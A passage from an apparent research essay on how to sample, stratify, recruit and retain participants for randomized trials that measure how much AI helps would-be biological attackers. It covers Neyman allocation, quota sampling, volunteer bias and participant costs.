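The largest gain, about 27 points, goes to someone with an unaided chance of 37%. With a stronger model, the person who gains most has a lower unaided chance. If AI multiplied the odds by 81, people with an unaided chance of 10% would gain most, rising to 90%. A recruitment plan based on last year's model may therefore oversample people who are more skilled than those this year's model helps most.

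In the table, S_h rises and falls with the gain from AI, so Neyman's rule gives extra places to near-threshold people. It does this because their results are hard to predict, regardless of how much AI helps them. The example's high-skill group gains only five points from AI, yet the rule gives it 58 places instead of 48. If everyone in a group failed without AI and succeeded with it, the effect would be as large as possible, but S_h would be zero and the rule would give the group no places. Researchers who want to find large effects therefore need a different rule for oversampling, with a different justification.

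### Testing whether AI helps at all

To detect an effect with as few people as possible, researchers should favour groups with a high ratio of effect to S_h. In the example, this ratio is 0.32 for the middle-skill group and below 0.1 for the other two. The previous section showed that enrolling only middle-skill people gives the best chance of detecting an effect but provides no estimate of the effect for other attackers.

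A compromise would be to enrol 20 low-skill, 110 middle-skill and 30 high-skill people. The average effect in this sample is 14.9 points, and a test of that average has about a 59% chance of detecting it, compared with 43% for the proportional sample. This average is three points too high for the modeled attackers because the sample has too many of the people whom AI helps most. Weighting the groups by their attacker shares gives the correct average of 11.9 points, with a standard error of 7.0 points, compared with 6.6 for the proportional sample. The researchers would use the unweighted average only to test for uplift and the weighted average to estimate its size, and should state this plan before the trial starts.

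Clinical researchers call a similar practice enrichment. They enrol patients who are likely to have the outcome under study or to respond to the treatment. The main trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, for instance, enrolled women whose tumours made too much of the protein that the drug attacks. Doctors can then test new patients' tumours and give the drug only to patients it should help. An AI developer usually can't limit a model to users with the same skills as the trial participants, so an enriched uplift trial can serve as a warning but isn't enough on its own to assess the risk of a general release.

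The best allocation depends on whether the developer must make one decision for everyone or can make a separate one for each group. In *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) look for the allocation that limits the harm from a wrong decision in the worst case. For a single decision based on the sample's plain average, they find that proportional allocation is best, because any other mix could make that average badly misleading. For separate decisions, the best numbers are proportional to (W_h S_h)^(2/3), which gives small groups more than their proportional share.

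Releasing one model to the public is a single decision, but a developer that gave verified scientists fewer restrictions than other users would be making separate decisions. Under the two-thirds rule, the example trial would enrol about 22, 79 and 59 people from the three skill groups, and the standard error of the overall average would be 6.5 points. The developer could therefore plan for separate decisions with almost no loss of precision in the overall average.

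### A study task is only one step

A trial task usually represents one step towards a weapon, but an attacker has to complete every step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk from the steps an attack requires and the probability of success at each. Someone near the threshold on one task may be far below it for all the steps combined.

Suppose a person must complete five independent steps and has the same chance of success at each. The chance of completing all five is the single-step chance raised to the fifth power. AI again triples the odds of success at every step.

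| Unaided chance at each step | Gain on one step | All five without AI | All five with AI | Gain on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 25% | 25 points | 0.1% | 3.1% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 3.1% | 23.7% | 20.6 points |
| 75% | 15 points | 23.7% | 59.0% | 35.3 points |
| 90% | 6.4 points | 59.0% | 83.4% | 24.3 points |

AI helps people who start with a 25% chance of completing a single step more than people who start at 75%, but over the whole chain of steps it helps the 75% group more than ten times as much as the 25% group. A recruiter who finds the threshold on one task and oversamples people near it would therefore pick people with too little skill to be near the threshold for a weapon.

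Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training from Amazon's study, partly because they would face compounding barriers at every stage. The 10% row in the table supports that argument for a model of this strength. But compounding also weakens the case for excluding graduates, because people who would already pass most of the steps in a long chain gain the most.

The overall gain is smaller if AI helps with only some steps. If a person has a 50% chance at each of the five steps and AI raises that to 75% for just one, their chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 4.7%. A 25-point gain in a trial of that one step would therefore correspond to an overall gain of less than two points.

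Real steps aren't independent either. Active Site describes the chance of finishing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the control arm's success rates of 55%, 18% and 12% gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of that arm finished all three. People who succeeded at one task were probably more likely to succeed at the others, and participants could attempt the third task only after passing the first. Researchers who multiply group averages will therefore tend to underestimate how many people can complete the chain, so they should have the same participants attempt several steps where possible.

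Gupta and colleagues avoided part of this problem by telling their graders to rate each stage of a plan as if all earlier stages had worked, and to rate the whole plan separately. Such ratings could show at which stages each skill group is near the threshold. However, they are still experts' opinions of written plans, and nobody can check them by carrying out all the stages.

Someone who succeeds at every laboratory step would still have more to do before carrying out an attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models what could follow, including the chance that the authorities stop the attacker and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%. His main scenario assumes that AI raises the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory from 20% to 40% among biologists with PhDs, and from 1% to 11% among people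 with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject. These figures are hypothetical assumptions, not trial results. Which group looks most important depends on the measure, since the PhDs gain twice as many percentage points but the graduates' rate rises 11-fold.

### Finding the threshold before the trial

Expert judgment is a poor guide to how hard a task will be. Before Active Site's trial, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. Pilot testing had also made the work look easier than it was. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard, but it proved much easier. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest that future studies may need larger pilots to estimate how many people will succeed unaided.

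The errors affect allocation as well as trial size. Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would make S_h about 0.63, but the observed rates make it about 0.33. If Active Site had also recruited trained people and estimated their S_h correctly, Neyman's rule would have given novices nearly twice the weight they should have had.

A small pilot can miss the threshold by a wide margin. If two of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The group could therefore be one where nearly everyone fails and adds little information, or one close to the point where help matters most.

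Recruiters could also give candidates a practical screening test about as hard as the trial task, and enrol more of those with middling scores. A test of general ability might help too, since reasoning scores predicted success in cell culture in Active Site's control arm. However, a single test is a noisy measure, so some people with middling scores will have skills well above or below the threshold.

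It may be easier to move the threshold than to find people who are near it. On the second day of its trial, Active Site added an easier standard for its warm-up task because participants had to pass it to continue and so few were passing. Adding easier milestones also moves the threshold. On Reflection AI's test, where 17 of 20 people scored zero, this would have helped much more than adding novices.

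### Changing the numbers partway through

In a two-stage design, researchers run a pilot with the first participants, estimate S_h from the results, and use Neyman's rule to divide the remaining places. This works well when the pilot is large but can fail badly when it is small. Yamin simulated the approach using data from an experiment on South African job applications, with men and women as the strata. After a pilot of 30 people, following the estimates led to a variance 72% above the minimum on average, compared with 5.6% for ignoring the pilot and using proportional numbers. Following the estimates was still worse after a pilot of 250, at 9.3%, and did better only after a pilot of 500, at 3.9%.

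The danger is greater for rare successes. In the invented example, a pilot with five beginners in each arm has a 74% chance of producing no successes among them. Their estimated S_h would then be zero, so Neyman's rule would give beginners no further places, although they make up a fifth of the attackers. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) studies the same weakness when the rule is used to divide people between arms. According to Yamin, it finds that a small pilot can leave the adjusted design less precise than an even split, however large the main trial is.

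Yamin proposes a more cautious rule, which is to use the numbers with the smallest worst-case loss across all values of S_h still plausible after the pilot. When the pilot provides little information, this means keeping proportional numbers and an even split between the arms. In the South African simulation, the rule made no change after a pilot of 30 or 100, and with a pilot of 500 its loss was 2.9%.

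He also suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) people, for a total of n, to choose the split between two arms. For 160 people that would be about 30, too few for his rule to have changed the split in any of the simulations. Dang and colleagues found that a pilot with a few dozen people in each arm of each group captures most of the benefit of a two-stage design. With three skill groups, a pilot that large would use most or all of the participants in a trial the size of Active Site's. At this scale, researchers should use a pilot to check the difficulty of the task and keep the group numbers close to proportional.

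Giving more places to the group with the largest early effect creates a further problem, because part of its lead is probably luck. Suppose AI helps two groups by the same ten points, and the first-stage estimate for each has a standard error of ten. The group that looks better will show an effect of 15.6 points on average. If researchers then add more people from that group and pool all the results, they will still overstate its uplift. They can avoid this by estimating the effect only from people enrolled after the change, which means discarding the earlier data.

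Any such change also requires enrolling participants in waves. Active Site randomized all its participants at once, so it could not have used early results to decide whom to enrol. A second eight-week wave would have doubled the length of the laboratory work, and AI companies might have released stronger models between the waves.

### Allowing for several attacker profiles

Researchers who can't agree on one attacker profile can choose group sizes that work reasonably well for several. To minimise the average variance of the estimated overall average across the profiles, they can replace W_h in Neyman's rule with the square root of the average of W_h², giving more likely profiles more weight in both averages.

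The previous section's revised profile had 70% low-skill, 25% middle-skill and 5% high-skill attackers. The table compares ways to divide 160 participants among these groups when either the original or the revised profile might be correct.

| Allocation (low, middle, high) | Standard error, first profile | Standard error, revised profile |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman's optimum for the first profile (14, 88, 58) | 6.4 points | 6.8 points |
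| Proportional to the first profile (32, 80, 48) | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Neyman's optimum for the revised profile (75, 70, 15) | 9.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Compromise, both equally likely (38, 77, 45) | 6.8 points | 4.7 points |

Compared with proportional numbers, the exact optimum for the first profile gains 0.2 points if that profile is right and loses 1.8 points if the revised profile is. The compromise is always within 0.7 points of the best possible result. It is also close to the proportional allocation for the first profile, which already had enough people in every group.

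Dang and colleagues derive related rules for estimating each group's effect. If researchers can say how likely each profile is, they should plan for the average profile. If they know only a range of possible profiles, they should plan for the one that would make the estimates least precise. If they know nothing about the mix of attackers, they should recruit from each group in proportion to the variance of its results. In the example, with an even split between the arms, that would mean about 10, 69 and 81 people.

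Planning for the worst case added only about 2% to the average error in one of Dang and colleagues' simulations. In the example, though, a developer that knew nothing about attackers would enrol only five beginners in each arm. Five is too few to show whether a new model had begun to help people with almost no training, so a minimum group size is just as important under this rule.

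## What can quotas achieve when participants are volunteers?

Quotas can give a trial the same mix of skill groups as the modeled attackers, but they can't make the volunteers in each group typical of that group. If half-trained people who volunteer benefit more from AI than half-trained people in general, the trial will overestimate uplift even when recruiters fill every quota. Enrolling more volunteers doesn't correct this. Researchers can reduce the error by drawing at random from the people who register and by measuring more of their traits, but some of it will remain.

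In stratified random sampling, researchers divide a list of the whole target population into groups and draw names at random from each. They know everyone's chance of selection, so they can calculate how far their estimates are likely to be from the true values. With quotas, they set a number for each group and accept whoever comes forward until the group is full. Robertson and colleagues note that complete lists are uncommon in trials of individuals, where researchers also can't control who agrees to take part. Uplift researchers face both problems, so in practice they would have to use quotas to reach the group sizes in the previous section. The standard errors in that section were calculated as if each group's volunteers were a random sample of the group, which they aren't.

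### Separate and crossed quotas

Recruiters who care about two traits can set a separate quota for each trait or a crossed quota for each combination. Separate quotas are easier to fill, but recruiters can meet all of them and still miss an important combination. For example, a hypothetical trial of 160 people could meet its separate quotas for biology training and AI skill without including anyone who has both.

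| | Good with AI | Poor with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology training | 30 wanted, 0 enrolled | 30 wanted, 60 enrolled | 60 wanted, 60 enrolled |
| No biology training | 30 wanted, 60 enrolled | 70 wanted, 40 enrolled | 100 wanted, 100 enrolled |
| Total | 60 wanted, 60 enrolled | 100 wanted, 100 enrolled | 160 wanted, 160 enrolled |

Suppose AI adds 30 points for people with both traits, 10 for those with only training, 4 for those with only AI skill and 2 for everyone else. The average uplift should be 9.1 points, but this sample would give 5.8. Reweighting can't fix this, as with any empty group.

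Separate quotas would be enough if skill with AI added the same number of points to the uplift of trained and untrained people, because the average would then depend only on how many people have each trait. Crossed quotas work without that assumption, but they require a share for each combination of traits, which a threat model may not provide. If 60 of 160 modeled attackers have training and 60 are good with AI, the number with both could be anything from zero to 60. A reasonable compromise is to set separate quotas plus a minimum for any combination that seems likely to gain a lot.

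### Matching an average

Recruiters could also try to match the attackers' average score on a skill test. Gini and Galvani did something similar in the 1920s, when they needed to preserve part of Italy's 1921 census before the original sheets were destroyed. They kept 29 of the country's 214 districts, chosen so that the sample's averages on several traits matched the national averages.

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that this kind of purposive selection is dependable only if the quantity of interest is linearly related to the matched traits. He plotted the districts' average income against their birth rate, one of the traits Gini and Galvani had used, and found that the relationship was far from linear. He also made up an example with nine districts in three groups. Four of the districts matched the overall average of the control trait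 exactly, and with a linear relationship the estimate from them was off by 0.14. With a curved relationship, the error grew to 2, on a true average of 3. Averaging the same four districts within their groups, then weighting the groups by size, gave an error of 0.08 in both cases. *Sample survey theory and methods* credits him with showing that stratified random sampling was better than the balanced samples of his day.

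An uplift trial could go wrong in the same way. If all the modeled attackers are half-trained and would score 15 out of 30 on a skill test, a sample with equal numbers of beginners who score 5 and experts who score 25 has the right average. But in the first section's example, AI adds two points for beginners and experts and 30 for the half-trained, so the trial would find an uplift of two points instead of 30. Recruiters therefore need to match the number of people at each skill level.

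### Selection within a group

Even with the right number of people at each skill level, the volunteers may differ from the rest of their group. The middle-skill group in the last two sections gained 20 points on average, with people who are good at using AI gaining 30 and the rest gaining 10. If half of the group is good at using AI, but those people are four times as likely to volunteer, they will make up 80% of the volunteers. The volunteers' average gain will then be (0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 10) = 26 points.

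The error in the overall estimate is

bias = sum over skill groups of W_h × (effect among the group's volunteers − effect in the whole group)

The bias here is 0.5 × 6, or three points, so a perfectly matched trial would give an average of 14.9 instead of 11.9. A larger trial reduces the standard error but not the bias, so its confidence interval is more likely to exclude the correct value.

| Participants | Bias | Standard error | Chance that the 95% interval includes the true effect |
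|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3 points | 6.7 points | 93% |
| 1,600 | 3 points | 2.1 points | 70% |
| 16,000 | 3 points | 0.7 points | Under 1% |

At the size of existing uplift trials, then, chance is a bigger problem than selection within groups. Selection matters more as trials grow, or when researchers pool several trials that recruited in the same way.

Xiao-Li Meng, whose effective sample size came up earlier, published a formula in 2018 that shows how severe the problem can be in large surveys. A survey that reaches a fraction f of the population is worth a random sample of roughly

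f / ((1 − f) × r²)

people, where r is the correlation between responding and the answer. If 2.3 million people respond out of 230 million and r is only 0.005, their answers are worth a random sample of about 400. Uplift researchers can't calculate r for their own trials because they never observe the effect of AI on an individual, let alone on someone who didn't volunteer.

### Evidence from polls and panels

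Before the 1948 US presidential election, the Crossley, Gallup and Roper polls all used quotas. According to *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, interviewers had to interview set numbers of people by area, sex, age, race, economic status and other traits. All three polls predicted that Thomas Dewey would comfortably beat Harry Truman, but Truman won. The failure is a reason for caution about quotas, but it doesn't show how much of the error they caused, since voters may also have changed their minds after the interviews.

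Claus Moser and Alan Stuart provided more direct evidence with an experiment they published in 1953. Researchers can't estimate sampling error from a single quota sample because nobody knows each person's chance of being selected. In *Sample Surveys*, Deming and Stuart describe a way round this, in which ten interviewers get the same quotas and each finds 100 families independently. The variation among the ten results shows how much the method's results vary from sample to sample. Experiments of this type, including Moser and Stuart's, found considerably larger sampling errors with quotas than with comparable random samples. Stuart considered quota sampling uneconomical and outdated.

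His verdict is less damaging for uplift trials, which can't draw a random sample of attackers instead. Recruiters could still borrow the method by having several teams fill the same quotas separately. If the teams' participants had very different results, the standard error from the usual formula would be too small. Similar results would be less informative, since every team might attract the same unusual people.

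Marsh and Scarbrough's *Testing Nine Hypotheses about Quota Sampling* reports that market research companies in Britain largely kept using quotas, while academics and government preferred random samples. Some American surveys combined the two methods. In one version, described in NORC's *A Comparison of Full Probability and Probability with Quotas* and used for half of the General Social Survey's sample in 1975 and 1976, interviewers went to a specified block and filled quotas from its residents. Uplift researchers could do something similar by choosing universities at random from a national list and then filling quotas at each one. The participants would still be volunteers, but they wouldn't all come from places near the researchers.

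Online panels have made quotas cheap to fill, because a company keeps a list of people willing to answer surveys. The people on the list are volunteers, so drawing names from it at random doesn't produce a random sample of the public. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) states that correcting the resulting bias requires information about the target population from outside the sample. *nonprobsvy* (2025), which describes software for analysing such samples, lists unknown self-selection as their defining weakness. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) presents statistical corrections more favourably, but quotes advice to avoid opt-in panels when the main aim is an accurate population estimate.

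A survey's topic can also influence who responds, as *Quota Sampling as an Alternative to Probability Sampling* found when it compared the two methods in a student society in northeast England. An advertisement that mentions AI could similarly attract chatbot enthusiasts.

### How much quotas can correct

Quotas work well when willingness to take part depends mainly on the trait that defines them. Olsen and Vasquez-Rossi (2023), in *Using Auxiliary Data to Guide the Recruitment of Sites*, tested this by simulating the recruitment of 100 schools from a list of 42,752. Schools in the lower half of the range on one trait had a 50% chance of agreeing, compared with 25% for schools in the upper half. Recruiters couldn't see this trait until they contacted a school.

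When recruiters chose schools at random within groups based on one trait, the sample's average on a second, hidden trait was off by 0.239 standard deviations. Adding a quota for each fifth of the hidden trait's range cut the error to 0.006. The quotas also slightly improved the match on a third, unused trait, because the traits were correlated. But recruiters had to contact 455 schools instead of 267, since they passed over about 161 whose quotas were already full.

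The method did much worse when there were few schools to choose from. In Alaska, which had 270, the quotas reduced the error only from 0.215 to 0.152 and shrank the average sample from 91 schools to 84. Recruiters for uplift trials may face the same difficulty when they look for people with rare laboratory skills.

This simulation is close to the best case for quotas. Within four of the five quota groups, every school had the same chance of agreeing, so almost all of the selection was between groups, where quotas can correct it. The simulation also measured how well the sample matched the population's traits, not the error in an estimated effect. Quotas on biology experience would help an uplift trial much less if people volunteered mostly out of enthusiasm for AI.

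### Tipton's method for schools

Education researchers have a similar problem with volunteers, and the statistician Elizabeth Tipton has developed a widely applicable way to recruit for their trials. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research reports that she and her colleagues examined 37 US education trials and found too many districts within driving distance of the researchers and too few small or rural ones. Tipton (2013), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, proposed letting an algorithm form the groups from many traits at once. Tipton and Olsen (2022), in *Enhancing the Generalizability of Impact Studies in Education*, turn the approach into a practical guide:

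1. List all the schools in the target population, with any traits that might change the programme's effect.
2. Use cluster analysis to sort the schools into about four to six groups with similar traits.
3. Give each group a share of the places equal to its share of the schools.
4. Put each group's schools in random order, or rank them by how close they are to the group's average.
5. Contact schools from the top of each list and replace any that refuse with the next one.

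Clustering avoids the large number of groups that crossed quotas can create. Crossing ten traits, each split into high and low, gives 1,024 combinations. Cluster analysis can reduce these to five groups because many traits are correlated. But members of the same group still differ. In Tipton and Olsen's invented example, which sorts schools into five groups, the groups account for only 43.8% of the variation in the chosen traits. The rest is variation between schools in the same group.

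When Tipton reanalysed a completed experiment, her method gave a better match on most traits than the original sample, even when many schools refused. But ranking schools by typicality can mislead if the effect changes sharply within a group. In the previous section's table, AI adds 25 points for someone with a 50% unaided chance of success, 15 for someone at 10% and about six for someone at 90%. If a group contained equal numbers of all three, its average gain would be about 15.5 points, but a recruiter who chose only the most typical people would find 25. Approaching the members of each group in random order avoids this problem.

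Uplift researchers can't follow the first step because there is no list of attackers. The closest procedure in Tipton and Olsen's guide is for "synthetic generalizations", in which the participants come from outside the target population. Researchers divide the target population into groups, calculate each group's share, sort the available candidates into the same groups and fill each group's share of the places. Tipton and Olsen warn that this needs stronger assumptions than recruiting from the target population itself.

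To apply cluster analysis to attackers, researchers could invent a list of, say, 10,000 people whose training, AI skill and resources follow the threat model, and cluster them. The clusters would depend on the assumptions used to create the list. If the modelers assumed that biology training and AI skill were unrelated, the clusters couldn't show whether real attackers with one usually have the other. Defining a few skill groups directly therefore seems simpler for a modeled population.

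The lack of a list also rules out a useful check that education researchers can make, which is to compare schools that agreed to take part with schools that declined, using records on both. Uplift researchers can compare volunteers with candidates who declined, but that doesn't tell them how closely either group resembles attackers.

### When taking part changes the result

Taking part in a trial can itself change how people perform. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, call this a trial engagement effect, meaning any effect of participation that doesn't come from the assigned treatment. Patients in a medical trial may get extra care, behave differently because they know researchers are watching, or take their medicine more reliably because staff keep in touch. Volunteers in an uplift trial have pay, supervisors,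 fixed hours and working equipment, all of which could affect how long they keep trying.

An engagement effect doesn't always distort uplift. Suppose that outside a trial, AI would raise a group's success rate from 20% to 40%.

| What taking part does | Without AI | With AI | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Adds 10 points in both arms | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
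| Multiplies success by 1.5 in both arms | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Adds 10 points only without AI | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Ung and colleagues show that the difference in points still applies outside the trial if participation adds the same amount to success in both arms. If participation instead multiplies success by the same factor in both arms, the ratio between them carries over. Neither holds in the last row, which could happen if a bonus kept people searching the internet when they would otherwise have given up, while people with AI would have carried on without it.

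No recruitment method can remove an engagement effect, since even a perfect random sample would still be taking part in a trial. Researchers could test for one by giving randomly chosen people in both arms a larger bonus or more frequent contact with staff, and checking whether the uplift changes. As with a comparison of skill groups, detecting a change in uplift would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size. In a laboratory, researchers also couldn't remove supervision to test its effect.

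### Reducing the error

The easiest improvement is to draw participants at random from everyone who registers in a group instead of taking the first to arrive. Suppose 300 middle-skill people register for 80 places and 60% of them are good with AI, but those people tend to register sooner and make up 80% of the first 80. The first 80 would gain 26 points on average, while a random draw of 80 would gain about 22, reducing the error in the overall estimate from three points to one. The remaining error comes from who chose to register, which the draw can't change. A random draw also requires more candidates than places, and recruiters may struggle to find even enough experts to fill their quota.

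Recruiting through several channels, as Amazon did, can reduce the remaining error if each channel attracts different people. Limiting the number from each channel would stop one enthusiastic biology society from filling a whole group. Researchers can also compare uplift between channels, although with 20 or 30 people from each they would detect only very large differences. Adding channels will not bring in people who ignore every advertisement.

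If researchers record more traits, they can reweight participants within a group. In the first-come sample, 64 of the 80 middle-skill participants are good with AI. If researchers know that only half of the target group is, they can count each of the 64 as 0.625 of a person and each of the other 16 as 2.5 people. The estimated gain then falls from 26 points back to 20, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from 51 unweighted participants. Tipton and Olsen recommend a related correction that uses traits collected during recruitment from both volunteers and people who declined.

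The 50% in that calculation is another assumption when applied to attackers. People planning an attack might be unusually motivated to learn to use AI, in which case enthusiastic volunteers could represent them better than typical members of their skill group. Weighting the volunteers to resemble the general public would then make the estimate worse. Researchers should choose weights that fit the attacker profile, or report a range if they don't know the share of attackers who are skilled AI users.

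Deming and Stuart point out that checking a nonrandom sample against outside figures can never fully validate it, because the trait that matters may be one nobody thought to check. In surveys, a high response rate at least limits how far the nonrespondents can shift the result. If three-quarters of a random sample respond and 60% of them have some trait, the true figure for the whole sample is within five points of 60% as long as between 40% and 80% of the nonrespondents have it. If only 2% of a skill group volunteers for a trial, the other 98% could change the answer completely.

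Researchers can still calculate how much volunteers would have to differ from attackers to change a decision. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if average uplift among attackers exceeds 10 points, and the matched trial gives 14.9. Leaving chance aside, and assuming the other groups' estimates are right, the true average would be below 10 only if middle-skill volunteers gained over 9.8 points more than middle-skill attackers. In the example, these volunteers gain six points more than the middle-skill group as a whole. If the attackers are typical of that group, the developer would make the right decision despite the biased sample.

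## Can enough people in each group be found and kept?

Recruiters can probably find enough beginners and students for an uplift trial, but they may not find enough highly skilled people who will stay for weeks. OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 biologists with PhDs, but asked each for only one session of up to five hours. No published uplift trial appears to have kept that many experts in a laboratory for weeks. When researchers want a fixed mix of skill groups, the hardest group to fill limits the size of the trial and delays its start. Higher pay and shorter tasks can help, but researchers still need to decide before recruiting what they will do if they can't fill a group.

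### How researchers recruit now

The fullest account of recruitment comes from the RAND-led interviews by Paskov and colleagues, who approached 53 people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, of which 15 were randomized trials, six were about biology, and seven examined whether AI could help attackers. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most studies used convenience sampling, recruiting people who were easy to reach through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches.

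If a trial of 110 people matched the attacker profile from the earlier examples (20% low-skill, 50% middle-skill and 30% high-skill), the three groups would have only 22, 55 and 33 people. The standard error of the overall estimate would be 8.0 points, compared with 6.6 for a trial of 160 people.

The interviewees said that real attackers were impossible to recruit and that some suitable people cost too much. One of them, who studied AI in legal work, recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. An uplift trial could similarly fill its expert group with doctoral students, but the group would then no longer match the attacker profile. AI might give the students knowledge that an experienced scientist already has.

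Some researchers deliberately choose a narrower sample to make results less variable or to keep more people until the end. Paskov and colleagues describe this as giving up some representativeness in exchange. Selecting reliable people helps preserve the planned mix of participants, but their patience may also change how much they get out of a chatbot. A determined attacker might be patient too, so unusually persistent volunteers aren't necessarily a worse match.

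These practitioners' accounts do not measure how often recruitment fails. Most interviewees were based in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies recruit for their own trials.

### Filling a scarce group

To fill the places in one skill group, recruiters need roughly

registrants = places / (group's share of registrants × share who accept)

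If highly skilled people make up 5% of registrants, enrolling 48 of them takes 48/0.05 = 960 registrants when everyone accepts a place. If only half accept, it takes 1,920. The table applies the same calculation to all three groups in the 160-person example.

| Skill group | Places | Share of registrants | Registrants needed if all accept | Registrants needed if half accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
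| Low | 32 | 80% | 40 | 80 |
| Middle | 80 | 15% | 534 | 1,067 |
| High | 48 | 5% | 960 | 1,920 |

By the time recruiters have 960 registrants, they will have turned away about 800, nearly all of them beginners. They will still have only about a 50% chance of having found 48 experts, because the number who register varies randomly. A 90% chance would take about 1,140 registrants. If half accept, these figures double to 1,920 and 2,280. Amazon got just over 2,000 registrants from more than 7,000 invitations, so at that rate 1,920 registrants would take about 6,700 invitations. Security checks would also remove some candidates.

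The largest matched trial that recruiters can run is the smallest value, across the groups, of

people available in the group / W_h

If 500 people register and all accept, 400 will be low-skill, 75 middle-skill and 25 high-skill. Because high-skill people have to make up 30% of the trial, it can have only 83 participants, and recruiters have to turn away more than 400 low-skill and middle-skill people.

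The scarce group also determines how long recruitment takes. At 60 registrants a week, recruiters would fill the low-skill places in the first week and the middle-skill places within nine weeks, but they would need 16 weeks to fill the expert places, or 32 if half of the experts decline. Some of the beginners who registered first would have found other work by then, so it makes more sense to look for experts first and advertise to beginners near the end.

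Targeted advertising reduces the number of registrants recruiters need. If a quarter of the people who answer an advertisement in a professional society are highly skilled, recruiters need 192 instead of 960. But people from one society may resemble each other more than they resemble other experts.

A trial with expert participants also needs experts as graders. Gupta and colleagues used 46 technical experts just to grade plans, most of whom would have had a PhD or been close to finishing one. A trial that also enrolled experts would have to recruit participants and graders from the same pool, and nobody could grade a trial they had taken part in. Pilots use up experts too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested testing the procedure on AI agents first. This could expose badly written instructions without using up scarce people, but it couldn't show how hard the laboratory work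 is.

Trials that model attackers as teams need many more participants. Filling 48 places with teams of three experts would take 144 people, or 2,880 registrants even if everyone accepted. METR expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder than trials of novices, partly because success is harder to define when the work is new.

### What participants cost

In summer 2026, Active Site advertised for novices to do eight weeks of laboratory work at four hours a day. The pay was $26.25 an hour, or $4,200 for 160 hours, plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. The role, *Humanities Research Fellow*, was specifically for humanities graduates with less than two weeks of laboratory experience, which makes it a simple example of advertising separately for one kind of participant. For the autumn, Active Site offered the same pay for a *Research Protocol Technician*. That role was open to people from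 a wider range of fields, including biology students, but excluded anyone currently doing biological laboratory research.

Experts cost two to four times as much per hour. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, aims to pay roughly $50 to $100 an hour to people who have or are working towards a master's degree or PhD in biology or a related field. Their work includes completing tasks so that FutureHouse can compare its AI with human experts. At those rates, 160 hours would cost $8,000 to $16,000 per person.

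If a 160-person trial paid its 48 experts $75 an hour and everyone else $26.25, total pay before bonuses would be about $1.05 million, compared with $672,000 if all the participants were novices. The experts, who make up 30% of the participants, would receive 55% of the pay. A large trial could afford this. The extra pay would have added about a fifth to the cost of Active Site's 2025 trial, which METR puts at $1.9 million. METR considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

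Getting enough of an expert's time may be harder. Active Site's participants have to come to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, every weekday morning or afternoon, and can't take more than three days' holiday. Hardly anyone with a full-time research job could do that. The experts who could might be between jobs or recently retired, and might use AI differently from employed experts. FutureHouse asks for at least five hours a week, which is easier to combine with a job, but 160 hours at that pace would take 32 weeks.

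Pay can also affect which people volunteer. In a second experiment on AI and programming, METR (2026) cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and found it harder to recruit and keep developers. More of them refused to do half their work without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason and the pay cut a contributing one, but both changed at about the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The missing developers were probably the ones AI helped most, which would make the measured benefit too small.

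As discussed in the previous section, chatbot enthusiasts are the most likely to volunteer, but METR's experience suggests that some will stay away if they might have to work without AI. In an eight-week trial with separate arms, control participants would go without it for all eight weeks. Recruiters can't assume which tendency will be stronger, but they can ask about AI use at registration and compare those who accept a place with those who decline. METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. Both would also make experts easier to recruit.

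### Selecting or training for AI skill

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested several ways to deal with differences in participants' AI skill. Researchers can screen candidates for skill at recruitment, train everyone before the trial, randomize separately within each level of experience, or adjust for skill in the analysis.

Accepting only people who are good with AI would make highly skilled participants even harder to find. If half of the highly skilled registrants qualify, the trial would need 1,920 registrants instead of 960, or 3,840 if half decline. Training participants costs much less. Active Site gave all participants a four-hour course on using AI before assigning them to arms, and the same course for 48 experts at $75 an hour would cost $14,400 in pay.

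But four hours may not be enough. One interviewee expected someone who had never used generative AI to gain little from it at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues also suggest that future trials train participants more thoroughly and more often. If the modeled attackers are experienced AI users, researchers may therefore have to filter for skill, even though filtering requires more registrants. Stratified randomization doesn't require more, but it can't replace filtering because it doesn't change who is enrolled.

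### When people leave

Researchers who fill every group can still lose the planned mix if people in one group drop out more often. High-skill participants might well do so, since they have better-paid work to return to. Suppose four of the 32 low-skill, eight of the 80 middle-skill and 24 of the 48 high-skill participants drop out, for reasons unrelated to AI or their chance of success. The high-skill share of the sample would fall from 30% to about 19%.

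If researchers analyse only the 124 who stay, the average uplift is 13.0 points instead of 11.9, because too few experts remain. Reweighting the groups brings the estimate back to 11.9, but with a standard error of 8.0 points instead of 6.6. Reweighting works only if the people who left each group would have had the same results as those who stayed.

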